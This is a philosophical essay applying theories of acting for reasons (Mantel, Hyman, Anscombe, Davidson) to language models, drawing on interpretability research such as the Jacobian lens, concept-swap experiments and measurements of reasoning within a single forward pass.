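Some philosophers start from the agent's abilities. In *Acting for reasons, apt action, and knowledge* (2013), Susanne Mantel compares acting for a normative reason with what Ernest Sosa calls an apt performance, one that succeeds because of the performer's competence. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the archer has shot skilfully and hit the target, but she has not hit it *through* her skill.

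In *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, Cunningham illustrates Mantel's later account with Cassidy, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. Cassidy needs three competences. An epistemic competence gives her beliefs that match the facts, such as the belief that she promised. A volitional competence gives her motivation to do what those facts favour, and an executional competence turns that motivation into a matching action. She goes to lunch in response to her promise if her going manifests all three together.

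This account explains why the startled driver doesn't act for a reason, since a jerking leg doesn't manifest an ability to carry out what one is motivated to do. It also handles the bike buyer without adjustment, because his purchase manifests his ability to respond to a shopkeeper's troubles rather than to his own interest in cycling. Errol Lord defends a related view in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), on which the relevant competence is knowing how to use a consideration as the reason it is.

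Mantel denies that her account is causal, because something that reliably indicates a belief could trigger a competence in place of the belief itself. Cunningham objects with the example of Cassidy, who represses her beliefs about promises out of shame. Her analyst has told her that her right eye twitches whenever she has such a belief. One day her eye twitches and she finds a lunch in her diary, so she infers that she believes she promised to go, and she goes. Cunningham doubts that she goes in response to the promise, because she can't use the repressed belief in her reasoning. If Mantel agrees and requires the belief itself to be the trigger, she loses her reason for denying that the account is causal.

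John Hyman argued in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) that recent work on dispositions can settle the dispute over causal explanations of action. His later example is a driver who takes a sleeping drug, becomes drowsy, crashes and is knocked unconscious. The drug made him unconscious, though not in the way it is supposed to, and nobody concludes from this that sleeping drugs don't cause sleep. Hyman thinks desires are dispositions too, so their occasional odd effects don't show that explanations by desires aren't causal.

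Schroeder replies that this doesn't answer whether there is more to the "because" than causation. He also doubts that people always have the relevant disposition. A stingy man may one day give a beggar £50, and saying that he was generous for two minutes only redescribes what he did. This example counts against dispositions understood as character traits, but less against competences, because someone can be able to respond to other people's needs and hardly ever do it.

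A more serious worry is circularity. Pharmacologists know how the drug sends people to sleep, so we can tell that the crash was not its proper effect. But if all we can say about the proper route from a reason to an act is that the agent responds to the reason, we have assumed what we meant to explain. Still, competences are easier to test than single causal chains. An archer who hits the target once may have been lucky, but we can ask her to shoot again from further away.

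### Anscombe's refusal

Anscombe thought it was a mistake to try to repair the causal account. In an essay on practical inference, she remarked that any causal connection we could recognize would be the wrong kind. On her view, we understand what it is to act for a reason from how people ask and answer "why?" and from the circumstances of the act.

Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, compares two people at a crossroads. One sees a sign pointing left and turns left without thinking. The other comes from a place without signposts and sees only a plank with a tapered end, which makes him decide to turn left. Both turn left because of the sign, but only the first follows it. According to the approach Browne draws from Wittgenstein and Anscombe, no general account explains the difference. We can only give examples and say that acting for a reason is acting like this, or like this. Browne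 denies that this commits Wittgenstein or Anscombe to the claim that reasons are never causes.

Davidson also despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, though he kept the causal theory. He thought that conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant chain would amount to an exact law linking attitudes to actions, and he held that there are no such laws. The difficulty remains for language models. A model's weights fix exactly how its input leads to its scores, but that law is stated in terms of lists of numbers, not danger or advice.

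Anscombe's reply is more convincing when applied to people than to models. We are used to judging whether a person followed a sign, so someone unfamiliar with signposts stands out. We have no settled practice for language models, so a list of human examples doesn't tell us whether the dose case belongs on it. Even if no causal condition defines acting for a reason, causal facts can show that somebody did not act for one. If we learned that the first traveller would have turned left at any plank, we would stop saying that she followed the sign.

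### Four models that answer B

Suppose four models all answer B to the original prompt, with its 8,000 mg of Tylenol.

- **Inference.** The model works out from the drug and the dose that the flatmate may be poisoned. This raises the score of whichever option would get her treated, which is B.
- **Keyword.** The word "Tylenol" alone makes the model choose the hospital option. Without that word it would have chosen the other one. Nothing in it represents a poisoning.
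- **Letter.** The model prefers the letter B to the letter A, whatever the options say. Chujie Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that many language models favoured particular letters in multiple-choice questions.
- **Injection.** The model fails to work out the danger and is about to answer A. An experimenter adds a representation of danger to the record halfway through the pass, and the later layers respond to it as they would have done if the model had produced it itself.

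All the repairs reject the keyword and letter models, but Davidson's original theory already excludes both, because no consideration about poisoning causes their answers by any route. They are therefore not really cases of deviance like that of the climber, whose reason does cause his grip to fail.

A small change makes the letter model more like the climber. Suppose the model does work out the poisoning, but this disrupts its comparison of the options, and it only then falls back on its favourite letter, B. Working out the poisoning now causes the answer that the poisoning favours. Brand's condition excludes this case because a breakdown comes between working out the poisoning and answering. The case also fails Bishop's and Peacocke's conditions, because the content of the danger does not determine which option the model chooses. It fails Mantel's as well, because falling back on B does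 not manifest a competence to respond to danger.

The inference model passes all the repairs except a strict reading of Brand's. Several layers may come between the poisoning and the letter, so the model passes Brand's only if we count from the last state, in which it has settled on recommending hospital. Its answer varies with the danger, as Bishop and Peacocke require. Mantel and Lord also require that this was not a fluke and that the model can usually recognize a dangerous dose and respond to it. None of these repairs determines whether the model's states are beliefs, desires or intentions.

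The repairs disagree about the injection model. Once the representation of danger is in place, everything proceeds as in the inference model, so the answer satisfies Bishop's condition and, on the lenient reading, Brand's. It also satisfies Peacocke's, unless he extends his ban on second agents who carry out the act to those who supply the reason. Mantel would deny that the model responds to the poisoning, even if its volitional and executional competences are working perfectly, because its representation of danger did not come from a competence to detect danger. Buckareff would presumably see the experimenter as a manipulator like the ones who press Plum's button.

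A human version of the case suggests that both sides are partly right. If a surgeon planted in the driver's mind the thought that a child was about to run out, she would brake because of that thought, and it would be her motivating reason, much as Othello's false belief was his. But she wouldn't be responding to anything in the street. Likewise, if the injection model has reasons at all, danger may be its motivating reason for B, but it isn't responding to the 8,000 mg as a reason. This also makes me doubt Buckareff's verdict, because the experimenter has changed what the model takes to be true, not how it responds.

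### Telling the four apart

All four models give the same answer, so we can't tell from one letter which of them we have. The table shows how each would answer after a single change, assuming the experimenter keeps injecting danger in every row except the last.

| Change | Inference | Keyword | Letter | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg instead of 8,000 mg | A | B | B | B |
| The options swap places, so that A is hospital | A | A | B | A |
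| "Acetaminophen" instead of "Tylenol" | B | A | B | B |
| Researchers erase any representation of danger | A | B | B | A |
| The experimenter stops injecting | B | B | B | A |

The model in the dose case answers A at 1,000 mg, so it is not the simple keyword or letter model. But changing the dose alone doesn't rule out the letter model that breaks down, which would also answer A at 1,000 mg because there is no poisoning to disrupt its comparison. If the user swapped the options at 8,000 mg, that model would still answer B, which would now mean letting her sleep.

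Changing the prompt cannot expose an experimenter who injects danger only when the dose is dangerous, because the model will pass the first three tests just as the inference model does. This experimenter is like the neurophysiologist who makes it his policy to match the patient's intentions. Bishop held that such a policy changes nothing, since the neurophysiologist still decides how the body moves. We can detect the experimenter only by looking inside the model or switching off the interference.

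The last two rows require experiments on the model's internals, and erasing a representation can do other damage. If the answer changed to A, we would want to check that the model could still answer unrelated questions and that erasing an irrelevant representation did not also change the answer to A.

Real models may also mix these processes. Suppose the poisoning adds 3 points to B's lead over A and a preference for the letter B adds another 3. After the options swap places, the two effects cancel out and the model is equally likely to say A or B. This model is like the person who vacuums early both because she won't have time later and because it annoys her neighbour, except that the model's preference for the letter is a cause but not a reason.

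### The random draw

Even in the inference model, a random draw may decide which letter the user sees. Suppose one version of the model gives B a probability of 0.97 and another gives it 0.55, with A taking the rest. In terms of scores, B leads A by

$$\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 3.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

If ten users send the same prompt, the chance that all ten get B is about 74% with the first version ($0.97^{10}$) and about 0.25% with the second ($0.55^{10}$).

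Chance at the last step need not break the link to the reason, though Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. The climber's nerves broke the link because they would have opened his hand no matter how he had meant to open it. Sampling does not break it, because B's probability still depends on the danger. Causes also do not have to guarantee their effects. Schroeder, who follows Anscombe on this, points out that someone may act because of a sudden desire that he could have resisted.

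B's probability alone doesn't tell us how much the poisoning contributed. For that we need to know how likely B would have been without it. Suppose the system draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs B if the number is below B's probability. Call this probability $p_1$ with the representation of poisoning in place and $p_0$ without it, where $p_0$ is the smaller. The share of B answers that would have been A on the same draw without the poisoning is then

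$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If B would have had a probability of only 0.05 without the poisoning, the share of B answers due to the poisoning is $0.92/0.97$, or about 95%, for the first version and $0.50/0.55$, or about 91%, for the second. But if a preference for the letter would have put B at 0.96 anyway, only about 1% of the B answers from a model that reaches 0.97 are due to the poisoning. A model with a lower probability of B can therefore depend on the reason far more than one with a higher probability. The formula measures only dependence, so a deviant route could produce the same figures.

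The random draw does limit what the reason explains, since the poisoning can't explain why one user got B and the next got A. It is harder to say whether the model gives an A answer for a reason. When B's probability is 0.97, a rare A is like a slip of the tongue by someone who meant to say "hospital". When it is 0.55, the model may have a reason for A too, if the flatmate feeling fine raised A's score. If nothing in the model favoured A, it gave that answer for no reason.

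A setting called temperature also affects how often the lower-scoring answer is drawn. The system divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The figures above assume a temperature of 1. At 0.1, B's lead in the second version grows from 0.2 to 2 points, and its probability rises from 55% to about 88%. The company that runs the model can make this change without altering anything the network computes about Tylenol. It would be strange if lowering the temperature gave the model a reason it had lacked before.

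People waver too, and something like chance may settle what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model that Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 for experiments in which people move whenever they feel like it. In the model, random fluctuations in the brain determine when they move, but only when no evidence or reasons constrain the decision. Perhaps similar fluctuations can tip a decision when someone's reasons are almost balanced. A woman who finds her flatmate beside an empty pill packet might be unable to decide whether to call an ambulance or wait. If a fluctuation tipped her towards calling, we would still say that she called because of the pills.

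When she wavers, she can notice that she is torn and count the missing pills or ring a doctor, and the narrow balance is itself a reason to do so. In the one-letter case, the model can do nothing about the draw. A closer human comparison is a woman who decides that she is 55% in favour of calling and asks a friend to draw one of a hundred tickets, 55 of them marked "ambulance". If he draws an ambulance ticket, the pills explain why so many tickets were marked that way, but she has left the choice between calling and waiting to the draw.

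## Whether considerations are computed and used inside a single forward pass

A model that infers that the flatmate may be poisoned can give the same answer as one that only reacts to the word "Tylenol". To tell which one a real model resembles, researchers have to look inside the forward pass for an intermediate consideration, meaning something the model works out on the way to its answer that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also have to show that the answer depends on it.

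### Why finding information is not enough

Researchers can train a probe to predict something, such as whether a dose is dangerous, from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains enough information to make the prediction, but the model's later layers may not use it. For example, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at a line break even in models that produced the rhyme using information from elsewhere. Similarly, a doctor could tell from the driver's racing pulse that she had seen something alarming, even though her pulse did not make her brake.

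A probe may also compute part of what it is meant to detect in the model. Suppose a team trains a probe on hundreds of prompts about safe and dangerous doses. The probe might learn that large numbers near a drug's name go with danger. It could then classify a dose as dangerous even if the model represents only the number and the name, and the inference to danger happens in the probe.

To avoid these problems, researchers can change one representation during the forward pass, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. This requires a method for identifying the representation of a single concept.

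### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces such a method, the Jacobian lens. The lens describes a record in the middle of the network by the words that record makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens, the team measured how small changes to a record at one layer affect the final record at the same position and at later positions. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. For example, if raising one number in the middle record by 0.01 raises a number in the final record by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each record, the table has nearly 17 million entries. The team averaged these tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

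$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t' \geq t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial f_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the record at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in prompt $p$, and $f_{t'}$ is the final record at the same position or a later one.

The team averaged across 1,000 unrelated prompts because a concept has different effects in different prompts. A representation of "spider" may push the model towards "8" in a question about legs and towards "web" in a question about homes. Averaging should largely cancel out these effects and leave a general tendency to say "spider".

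To read a record, the team multiplies it by the averaged table and then does what the network itself does after its last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm step rescales the result, and $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens describe what the record contains. The J-space is the part of the record that a small number of such tokens, usually no more than 25, can capture.

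The method researchers use to read a model's layers can affect which intermediate steps they find. The tuned lens, an older method, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the Jacobian lens on a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", and only then "red". Anyone relying on the tuned lens might have concluded that the model reached the answer without first identifying Mars.

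A reading from the Jacobian lens still shows only that a concept is present. The lens reflects what a representation does on average, so the later layers may not use that concept in a particular prompt.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens gives each token its own direction in the record, so researchers can measure how much of a concept a record contains and change that amount. To exchange two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", Gurnee and colleagues calculate

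$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

The matrix $V$ holds the directions for the two concepts. Multiplying the record by its pseudoinverse, $V^{\dagger}$, gives $c$, the amount of each concept in the record, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If a record contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The rest of the record stays the same, and the forward pass continues with the edited record.

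The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". This is a two-hop question, from webs to spiders and then from spiders to eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the team swapped the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant", its top answer changed from 8 to 6.

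After the swap, the model gave the number of legs on an ant. If the swap had only damaged the model, we would expect an arbitrary wrong answer. A simple association between spinning webs and the number 8 can't explain the result, because the prompt still mentioned webs. The later layers must have taken the animal from the record and used it to compute the number of legs.

The team then tried 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the original concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the replacement. This happened in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few questions, chance may account for some of the difference between Haiku and the larger models. But chance can't explain the success rates, since a random disturbance would rarely produce the one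 answer the researchers had predicted.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so swapping the animal could have changed the answer directly, without any reasoning about animals. To check this, the team also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the animal swap had worked by changing the number directly, both kinds should have taken effect at about the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

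### Which part of the representation does the work

A further experiment used probes that the team had built without the lens. To build the probe for an intermediate concept such as China, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

The team split each probe into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop questions. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, about as often as swapping the lens's own directions (60%). Swapping the much larger remainder changed it as predicted in 28%.

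Even the 28% success rate seems to have depended mostly on the J-space. Changing the remainder at one layer can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which could then change the answer. When the team prevented this by holding the J-space part at its original value, the rate fell to 6%.

This result confirms that the success of the original swaps was not just an artifact of the lens. It also shows that probes can be misleading, since most of what they had picked up about China contributed little to the answer, and a researcher could not have told from the probes alone which part mattered.

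### Repeat or switch

In the two-hop questions, the model uses an unstated fact to reach another fact, whereas in the dose case it recommends one of two options. In the experiment closest to the dose case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to decide, after a happy or sad outcome, whether to repeat its last choice, A, or switch to B. It could reply with only one character, so it had no room for reasoning text.

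Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the full stop that ended the prompt, where only "repeat" appeared strongly after a happy outcome and only "switch" after a sad one. The prompt mentioned both strategies, so both should have appeared strongly each time if the lens output had only reflected the words in the prompt.

When the team swapped the two strategies, the model reversed its usual answers, giving B after the happy outcome and A after the sad one. The prompts still contained the words "happy" and "sad", so if the model had gone straight from "happy" to A, the swap should have made no difference.

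The experiment therefore tests two causal links. Changing the outcome in the prompt changed the strategy in the record, and changing the strategy in the record changed the letter. In the driver's case, we could test the first link by putting a fence between the ball and the road, but we can't replace her thought of a child to test the second.

The representation that the lens labels "switch" might be just an early form of the letter B, since switching after a last choice of A means choosing B. Histories that end in B could test this, because switching then means choosing A. If installing "switch" after such a history made the model answer A, the representation would have to concern the strategy, since it would favour different letters depending on the last choice. The position of the words is already some evidence against the letter reading, because they appear at a full stop in the user's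 message, where predicting the next token doesn't require representing a strategy.

A swap also leaves open whether "repeat" produced A in the ordinary run. It removes one representation and adds another, and the added "switch" might be strong enough to produce B either way. The researchers could test this by removing "repeat" and adding nothing. If the probability of A fell from, say, 98% to 50%, the original answer would have depended heavily on the strategy, but if it fell only to 97%, something else would have been producing it.

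"Repeat" is also closer to an intention than to a reason. The reason to choose A again is that A turned out well, much as the possible child is the reason to brake. The team changed that reason only through the prompt, and intervened inside the model only on the strategy that followed from it. The letter the model chose depended on the content of the strategy, as Bishop's repair of the causal theory requires of an intention. But the model might have got from "happy" to "repeat" by a fixed association. The team could test this by telling the model in the prompt that whichever choice worked last time will fail next time. If the model adopts a strategy because it makes sense given the outcome, a happy outcome should then lead to "switch".

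As with the spider, the dose prompt doesn't mention the poisoning, and as with "repeat" and "switch", the model has to choose. A team could use the lens to look for words such as "danger" or "poison" in the record at the end of the prompt and replace them with "safe". If the model chose B because of the danger, its answer should change to A. If the options are reversed, the same swap should change the answer from A to B. An unrelated swap, such as "spider" for "ant", should change neither answer.

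### Earlier doubts

In 2024, there was still good reason to doubt that models could combine facts within a single pass. That year, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on invented facts, such as who is married to whom and where each person was born. When the two facts needed for an answer came from separate documents, the models could combine them if they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise did no better than chance.

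In the same year, Eden Biran and colleagues offered an explanation for some failures on questions about real facts. A model may identify the spider only after the pass has gone through the layers that store facts about spiders. Since a result can't return to an earlier layer, the model can't then look up the number of legs. The team tested this by copying the record from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the pass continue from there. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion*, this improved the models' performance on such questions, so in some cases the models had worked out the intermediate fact too late to use it.

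More recent studies of small models have found similar results. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used synthetic text with two-hop questions whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed models that run through their layers twice and receive the intermediate entity as a token at the start of the second run, much as if they had written it down. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only the answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they could still recall both facts.

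Some models have trouble even when they don't need to recall anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question, each in one short sentence. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

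These failures are compatible with the successful swaps, which used much larger models and well-known facts. Zhang and Chen's questions are hard because the model has never had to use the intermediate entity in this way, whereas ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice in using facts about spiders or France. The failures suggest that a model's ability to use a consideration without writing it out depends on such practice. Models get this practice for the dose case, since people have written a great deal about Tylenol overdoses. A model might do much worse with a new drug if it had learned the drug's active ingredient from one document and the safe dose of that ingredient from another.

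A model may answer a two-hop question correctly because its training data contained the answer in a similar sentence, without combining any facts. High scores alone therefore can't show that a model uses intermediate facts. Swaps are better evidence because a memorized answer about web-spinning animals should stay the same when "ant" replaces "spider". Memorization may explain some of the 30% of swaps that failed in the larger models.

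### Whether the steps run in order

If a model reasons from webs to spiders to eight legs, we would expect it to represent the spider before the number. Claude Opus 4.5 showed this kind of order clearly when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. Experiments that replaced activity at different depths found the same order.

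With longer chains of facts, the final answer can show up before the first intermediate entity. Liu and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They copied activations from the middle of a pass into a separate prompt and had the model continue that prompt, then used the continuation to identify what the activations encoded. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first showed up around layer 4 on average, at the end of the question. The first intermediate entity, which the question didn't name, showed up only around layer 6, at the end of the name that the question started from. The team didn't find this reversal in two-hop questions, and it became more pronounced as the number of hops increased.

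Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers in these models retrieve many related facts at once, including likely answers, and later layers select the relevant ones, so the models do not simply take one step after another. The researchers compare the early retrieval of an answer to intuition.

This matters for whether the model acts for a reason. If "hospital" appeared in the dose case before anything about poisoning, the poisoning might have no effect on the answer, like an excuse someone thinks of after making up her mind. But the poisoning could still affect the answer after an early guess. Similarly, a driver's foot may tense at any sudden movement near the road, but whether she presses the pedal may still depend on whether she sees a ball or a blowing leaf.

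To see how much the early recall mattered, Liu and colleagues disrupted the early activity at the end of the questions. In GPT-J, the weaker model, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than disrupting the activity at the question's subject. In Llama 3, it had a much smaller effect than disrupting the subject. The stronger model therefore seems to have relied less on early guesses, although we can't tell from two small models whether this holds for larger ones. The method for reading the records also runs the model on them, so it could produce an answer that the record did not yet contain but that the model could easily work out from it.

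### How much fits into one pass

Choosing between "repeat" and "switch" takes few steps, but some decisions require many more. Researchers have tried to measure how much a model can work out before its first token. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organization, found that recent models can answer some two-hop and three-hop questions about real facts without reasoning text. He also found that recent models benefit from filler tokens, such as a string of numbers or a repetition of the question, between the question and the answer.

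Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested filler tokens in 13 models on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers and counting the variables in a piece of code. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the answer, but accuracy still rose by up to 13 percentage points. Because the researchers supplied the filler, the network could process it together with the question before producing any output. Filler adds positions at which the network can compute, but no layers, so it may help more with work the network can do in parallel than with a long chain of steps.

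But extra computation can't fully explain the benefit, which varied with the kind of filler, the task and the model. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt most without worked examples helped most when the prompt included several. In one test, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from receiving any information from the question, so the computation there could not have been work on that particular problem. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

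Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured silent reasoning by how long the same questions take people. With a large team, they gave 43 sets of questions to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and prevented them from writing any reasoning before their answers. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time $t$ that a person needs. In its general form, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model, such a curve is

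$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

A model's time horizon is the value of $t$ at which its chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The team estimated that the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. That interval corresponds to growth by a factor of about 1.4 to 4.5 a year. If the central trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

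The team measured some of the human times but used Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for others. Some questions also tested recall, so a model may have remembered something that a person would need three minutes to work out. But the test may underestimate models that normally write out their reasoning, because they rarely have to answer at once. As a check, the team also measured each question by the number of reasoning tokens another model, o3-mini, needed to answer it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could silently answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

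Ward and colleagues also note that most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out. Even so, three minutes is far more than the dose case requires. Someone who knows roughly how much Tylenol is safe needs only a few seconds to see that 8,000 mg is too much and that the flatmate should go to hospital. The time horizon can't show whether a model reaches that conclusion in the same way, but it makes it hard to argue that a model couldn't make the inference in a single pass.

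### Failed swaps and missing words

Swaps often fail, even in the models for which the method works best. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses a single concept to answer many questions. When they exchanged France for China, for example, the model gave the country's capital, language and continent as if the prompt had named China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps made the predicted answer the model's top answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101.

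Most of the failed swaps were ones where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. Swaps usually worked for countries, which appeared strongly, and usually failed for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other part of its activity, or it may represent them in the J-space in a way that the lens doesn't pick up, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model didn't use the concept. In some routine tasks, the swap has no effect even though the concept is clearly visible, possibly because the model does those tasks automatically.

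The lens also has directions only for concepts that a single token can express. When a model recognizes a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to hijack it, the lens shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the researcher has to put them together. In the dose case, the important consideration might be delayed liver damage, which has no single token, so a search for "poison" might find nothing even if the model represents the danger. The team has begun to extend the method to longer phrases.

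The lens's most important limitation for our purposes is that it produces a list, which doesn't show how the model relates the items to one another. The list for the spider question might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight", and the list for the dose case might contain "danger", "liver" and "hospital". The second list would not show whether the model represents the flatmate as being in danger, or hospital as a way to help her. Those relations would make the danger a reason to recommend hospital, and researchers have to infer them from how the answer changes when the prompt does. Suppose the user instead says that the flatmate has taken only 1,000 mg but his cat has eaten something poisonous. The lens might show "danger" again, but a model that keeps track of who is in danger should not recommend hospital for the flatmate.

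### Nanda's replication

Anthropic ran all the swap experiments described so far on its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers tried to repeat some of them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. His account appears alongside commentary by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

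Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. His team could read and change intermediate concepts in questions involving more than one language. Swapping concepts weakly shifted the model's reports of what it was thinking of in the expected direction, and the team had moderate success getting it to hold a concept in mind on request. But the experiments with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks his team may have made mistakes or Qwen may not be capable enough.

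The two-hop questions gave a less clear result. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. We would expect this if the model didn't take two steps. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might represent Frenchness in general and, at the same time, represent that the question asks for a capital. Adding the two would give Paris, without a separate step from France to its capital. Swapping in "China" could then change the answer to Beijing simply because the representations of a country and its capital have so much in common.

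Nanda doesn't think this happens in Claude, because the intermediate swaps there worked at an earlier stage than the answer swaps. He suspects his own questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. That explanation is reasonable, but it means his replication doesn't independently confirm the two separate steps. Spiders and the number 8 are a better test than France and Paris because they have much less in common.

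The choice between "repeat" and "switch" is even harder to explain in this way, and Nanda found it particularly compelling. He couldn't think of another good explanation for why the end of the user's message would contain a strategy that the letter then depended on. However, his team's list of replicated experiments doesn't include it, so the best evidence that a model can make a one-letter choice through an unwritten intermediate step still comes from a single laboratory.

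## Whether silent computation is deliberation or automatic response

If a large model can work out an unstated consideration and use it within one forward pass, perhaps it deliberates in the dose case without writing anything down. It would then resemble a woman who thinks a question over silently before giving a one-word answer. But the pass might instead resemble her recognition of a friend's face, which takes in a lot of information without her thinking anything over.

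### Steps, control and stopping

The tenant choosing between two flats thinks in steps, as when a low rent makes her wonder about the heating bills. Steps alone would not make this deliberation, since digestion has stages too. She also has some control over what she considers. She can go back to the length of the commute, or try to put the pretty kitchen out of her mind. She can stop when she has thought enough, or sleep on it if the flats still seem equally good.

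A forward pass can contain intermediate steps. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 49 through the intermediate values 21 and 42, and in the spider question the later layers used what the earlier layers had computed.

But the model can't adjust how long it computes, because every pass runs through all the layers, whether the question is easy or hard. If A and B have nearly equal scores at the end, the model can't run the layers again before the system picks a letter. The later layers also run even when the answer is already fixed as B in the middle layers. A model that is allowed to write reasoning text can keep writing until it has an answer, which is much closer to what the tenant does.

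Some networks can vary the length of a pass. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2019) described the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and can learn to stop sooner at some positions than at others. Stopping at a learned threshold need not be a decision, since a kettle also switches off at a threshold without deciding to. It would look more like a decision if the network spent longer on the flatmate than on an equally hard quiz question because a mistake about her would matter more.

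### Thinking of something on request

It is harder to judge whether a model has any control over what it considers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several relevant experiments. In one, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". The team also asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, and "nine" appeared in the later layers and "seven" in still later ones. The copied sentence showed no sign of either task.

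Over many trials, the concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared often when the model was told to think about it, and sometimes when the model was told to ignore it. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear sometimes still do. Larger models tended to be better at bringing a concept to mind.

Some of this may be priming rather than control, because just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The word "citrus" alone might have brought up "orange". The arithmetic is better evidence of control, since neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the instruction and the model had to calculate both.

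The team also found possible signs that the model registers a failure of control. They told it not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the team told the model to think about the concept. But the team did not show that the lapse itself produces these words, and an instruction to suppress a thought might produce them whether or not the model succeeds.

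Dehaene and colleagues report an experiment by the same team that gives stronger evidence of control. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was asked to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the representation of France from the earlier layers of the workspace, the model could still name the implied country nearly as well. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. It seems to have needed an early representation of France to avoid giving the obvious answer.

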